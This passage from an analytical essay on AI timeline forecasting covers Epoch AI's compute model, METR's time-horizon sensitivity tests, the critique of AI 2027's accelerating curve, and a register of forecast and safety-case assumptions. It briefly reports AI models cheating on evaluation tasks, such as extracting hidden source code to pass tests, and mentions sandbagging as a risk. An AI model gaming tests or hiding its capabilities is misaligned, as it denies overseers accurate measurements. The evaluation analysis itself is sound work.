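A is the gain from better algorithms, I is the money spent on the training run, F is the computing per dollar, and T is the effective compute required. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulation runs that have passed T by then. With Epoch AI's default values, that chance was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

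The simulation stops inputs from growing forever. For example, it replaces projected spending v with

l · (1 − e^(−v/l))

where l is the most the world might spend on one training run, which is also uncertain. When v is far below l, the formula returns almost exactly v, and however large v becomes, the result never exceeds l.

All of this handles uncertainty in the inputs. Every run still assumes that transformative AI arrives once effective compute passes T. If transformative AI also needs data nobody has collected or a method nobody has found, the date will be too early in every run, and more runs won't reveal the error. Epoch AI warned that the results didn't represent its authors' overall view. It added that models like this one can overstate the chance of very long timelines, compared with models that explain why investment and research grow.

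Sampling also won't reveal a mistake in the code or in how people interpret the output. Epoch AI later fixed a bug that had made the compute requirement far too low in a small percentage of runs. Until January 2024, its charts showed a forecast conditional on transformative AI arriving this century.

To test a model's form, someone has to build a model with a different form and compare the two. Whitfill and colleagues' compute model, for instance, can't produce a software-only singularity at any parameter values. A forecaster can also sample from several forms, but only those she has thought of, and she usually sets their weights by her own judgement.

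### METR's tests of its own numbers

In a January 2026 essay published by METR, one of the main researchers behind its time-horizon work wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026). In March, METR tested how much its choices of tasks and methods affect the results. Claude Opus 4.6's result was the most sensitive to these choices because its time horizon was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

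| Choice | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the estimated lengths of tasks | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, removing the model's failures on very short tasks lowers its 50% horizon, even though its record improves. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks. If a model with a predicted success rate of 99.9% succeeds only 90% of the time, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to fit those failures better. A flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one. None of METR's tasks takes more than 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve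 at the long end. With the failures on short tasks removed, the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

METR also tested its choice of curve by trying others. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit had the same steepness for every AI model. METR's standard method, which estimates a separate steepness for each model, didn't predict those results quite as well.

The correction for task lengths is more speculative. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The largest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated. METR added more noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained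 increased the horizons by anywhere from 0% to 150%, so the figure of 7 hours 38 minutes is only a rough estimate.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could therefore raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR partly tested for this by leaving out public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

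METR concludes that reasonable changes generally leave the results inside its confidence intervals. That is true of each change alone, but the last row of the table is close to the 5-hour lower bound of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Varying one choice at a time therefore overstates how robust the 12-hour estimate is. METR still considers the range of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and adding tasks helps. METR reports that when it enlarged its task set in January, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

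In June, the rule for scoring cheating mattered more than any of these choices. METR's three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and over 270 hours) differ only in that rule. If horizons double every four months, the lowest estimate is almost eleven months of progress behind the middle one and more than eighteen behind the highest. METR's alternative curves lowered recent models' horizons by at most 35%, which is equivalent to two and a half months of progress.

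How to score cheating depends on what the number is for, so more data won't settle it. An employer wants the task done properly and should count cheating as failure. Someone writing a safety case should be more cautious, because extracting hidden source code to pass a test takes skills that could also help in an attack. A forecast or safety case that quotes the 11.3-hour figure should state the scoring rule beside it.

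### The dispute over AI 2027's dates

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Part of that model extended METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. In a large share of the model's simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

Growth like this has a built-in deadline. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for all the doublings that will ever happen is

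T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. The OECD's accelerating path also becomes infinite, 70 months after GPT-5. Titotal objected that this makes the measured starting point almost irrelevant. The table illustrates this with a four-month first doubling and a target of 167 hours.

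| Starting horizon | Months if every doubling takes 4 months | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 38 | 25 |
| 1 second | 77 | 35 |
| 1 billionth of a second | 196 | 40 |

A forecast that barely changes when today's AI is assumed to be almost a trillion times weaker depends little on today's measurements and mostly on the shape of the curve. Titotal also ran the accelerating curve backwards with the forecasters' own parameter values and found that it matched METR's past data poorly. Neither problem would show up in the width of the forecast's range. The simulations sampled from several shapes of growth, but the forecasters chose how much weight each one got.

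Lifland, replying for the team, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended the acceleration. An AI that can match people on tasks of any length effectively has an infinite horizon, which growth with a constant doubling time never reaches. If such an AI is possible, growth has to speed up at some point. This is a good argument for eventual acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right rate.

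In December 2025 the team replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding about three years later. The main reason was that the team now assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. After METR's November 2026 estimate of this speedup for Anthropic, the forecasters moved their dates back to 2027. If METR is right, the assumption about the speedup was less accurate in the new model than in the old one, even though the new model was better.

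That doesn't show the original model was sound, because the superhuman coder hasn't arrived and a forecaster can get roughly the right date from a badly justified curve. The critique was still useful because it identified which assumption determined the forecast, so the team could watch for evidence about it.

### What Europe asks developers to write down

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which they can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, commit to part of this. Under the Code's safety chapter, each company defines risk tiers, mostly in terms of what its models can do. It must then estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts made with other developers.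 The company must justify the estimate, including the "underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

In practice this requires a capability forecast with its assumptions written down. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, is the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the Code.

| The Code asks for | OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; none yet for harmful manipulation |
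| The safeguards each tier would require | General commitments to match safeguards to capability, not set out by tier |
| An estimate of when the next tier will be reached | None |
| Assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate | None |
| Trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments | An updated model, or reason to believe a model's risks have changed |
| Responsibility for managing risk | Named OpenAI companies, with board oversight for EU purposes |

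Outsiders can't tell from the missing estimate whether OpenAI broke the Code, because the Code lets companies publish a shortened version while the European AI Office receives the full one, which may contain dates. OpenAI also says that its tiers for loss of control, except those for self-improvement, are exploratory, so any dates for the exploratory tiers would be hard to interpret.

The framework's top tier for cyberattacks covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "Critical" in essentially the same way. In August, less than three months after publishing the summary, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach that level. An estimated date published in May would have let outsiders see whether OpenAI expected this, and governments could have used it as a warning.

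### A register of six assumptions

A register has a row for each assumption, listing the evidence for it, what happens if it is false, a signpost, and an owner who must watch the signpost and act on it. Barrett and colleagues' method for passing confidence up a safety case could show which assumptions matter most, but a register is useful even without probabilities.

This table combines the two examples from the stress tests. The first three rows belong to the forecast that AI will reach a 167-hour horizon in May 2027. The other rows belong to the safety case for a model with a measured horizon of 4 hours, a danger level of 40 hours, and stronger safeguards due in eight months.

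| Assumption | Evidence | Effect if false | Signpost | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading models' horizon doubles every four months | METR's measurements since 2024, with wide intervals | At seven months, the date moves to May 2028; at 89 days, to January 2027 | Two leading models in a row fall outside the projected range, on tasks they still often fail | The forecaster |
| Compute keeps growing at its recent pace | Spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic in late 2026 | If it grows half as fast, the date moves to about September 2028 | A leading developer cancels or postpones a large data-centre contract | An analyst who follows company finances |
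| No developer or government imposes a long pause | The training pauses of 2026 lasted weeks | The forecast no longer applies | A pause of more than three months, or a signed agreement | A policy analyst |
| The safety-case model's true horizon is at most 8 hours | METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two; no sign of sandbagging | At 16 hours, the danger arrives in month five | A separate team with better tools gets above 8 hours, or detected cheating falls sharply without explanation | The head of evaluations |
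| The developer's horizon doubles no faster than every 105 days | The central forecast is four months, but METR measured 89 days for leading models since 2024 | The danger arrives before the safeguards | An internal model exceeds the horizon projected for its date | The head of safety |
| The safeguards are ready in eight months | The team's plan and its record on earlier upgrades | A delay of more than about five weeks leaves the model unprotected | The first milestone slips by two weeks | Someone outside the team that builds them |

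The assumption in the fifth row needs attention first, because its evidence includes a pace at which it would fail. The developer can try to finish the safeguards sooner (a shaping action). As a hedge, it can prepare a weaker model that could replace this one at short notice.

The first and fifth rows also show why forecasts and safety cases belong in the same register. Both kinds of document depend on how fast horizons grow, but an investor using the forecast worries about slow growth, while the developer's safety case fails if growth is fast. A company that keeps them separate might promise investors a doubling every three months and assure regulators that four months is a cautious estimate. An outside reviewer who saw both figures in one register could ask which the company believes.
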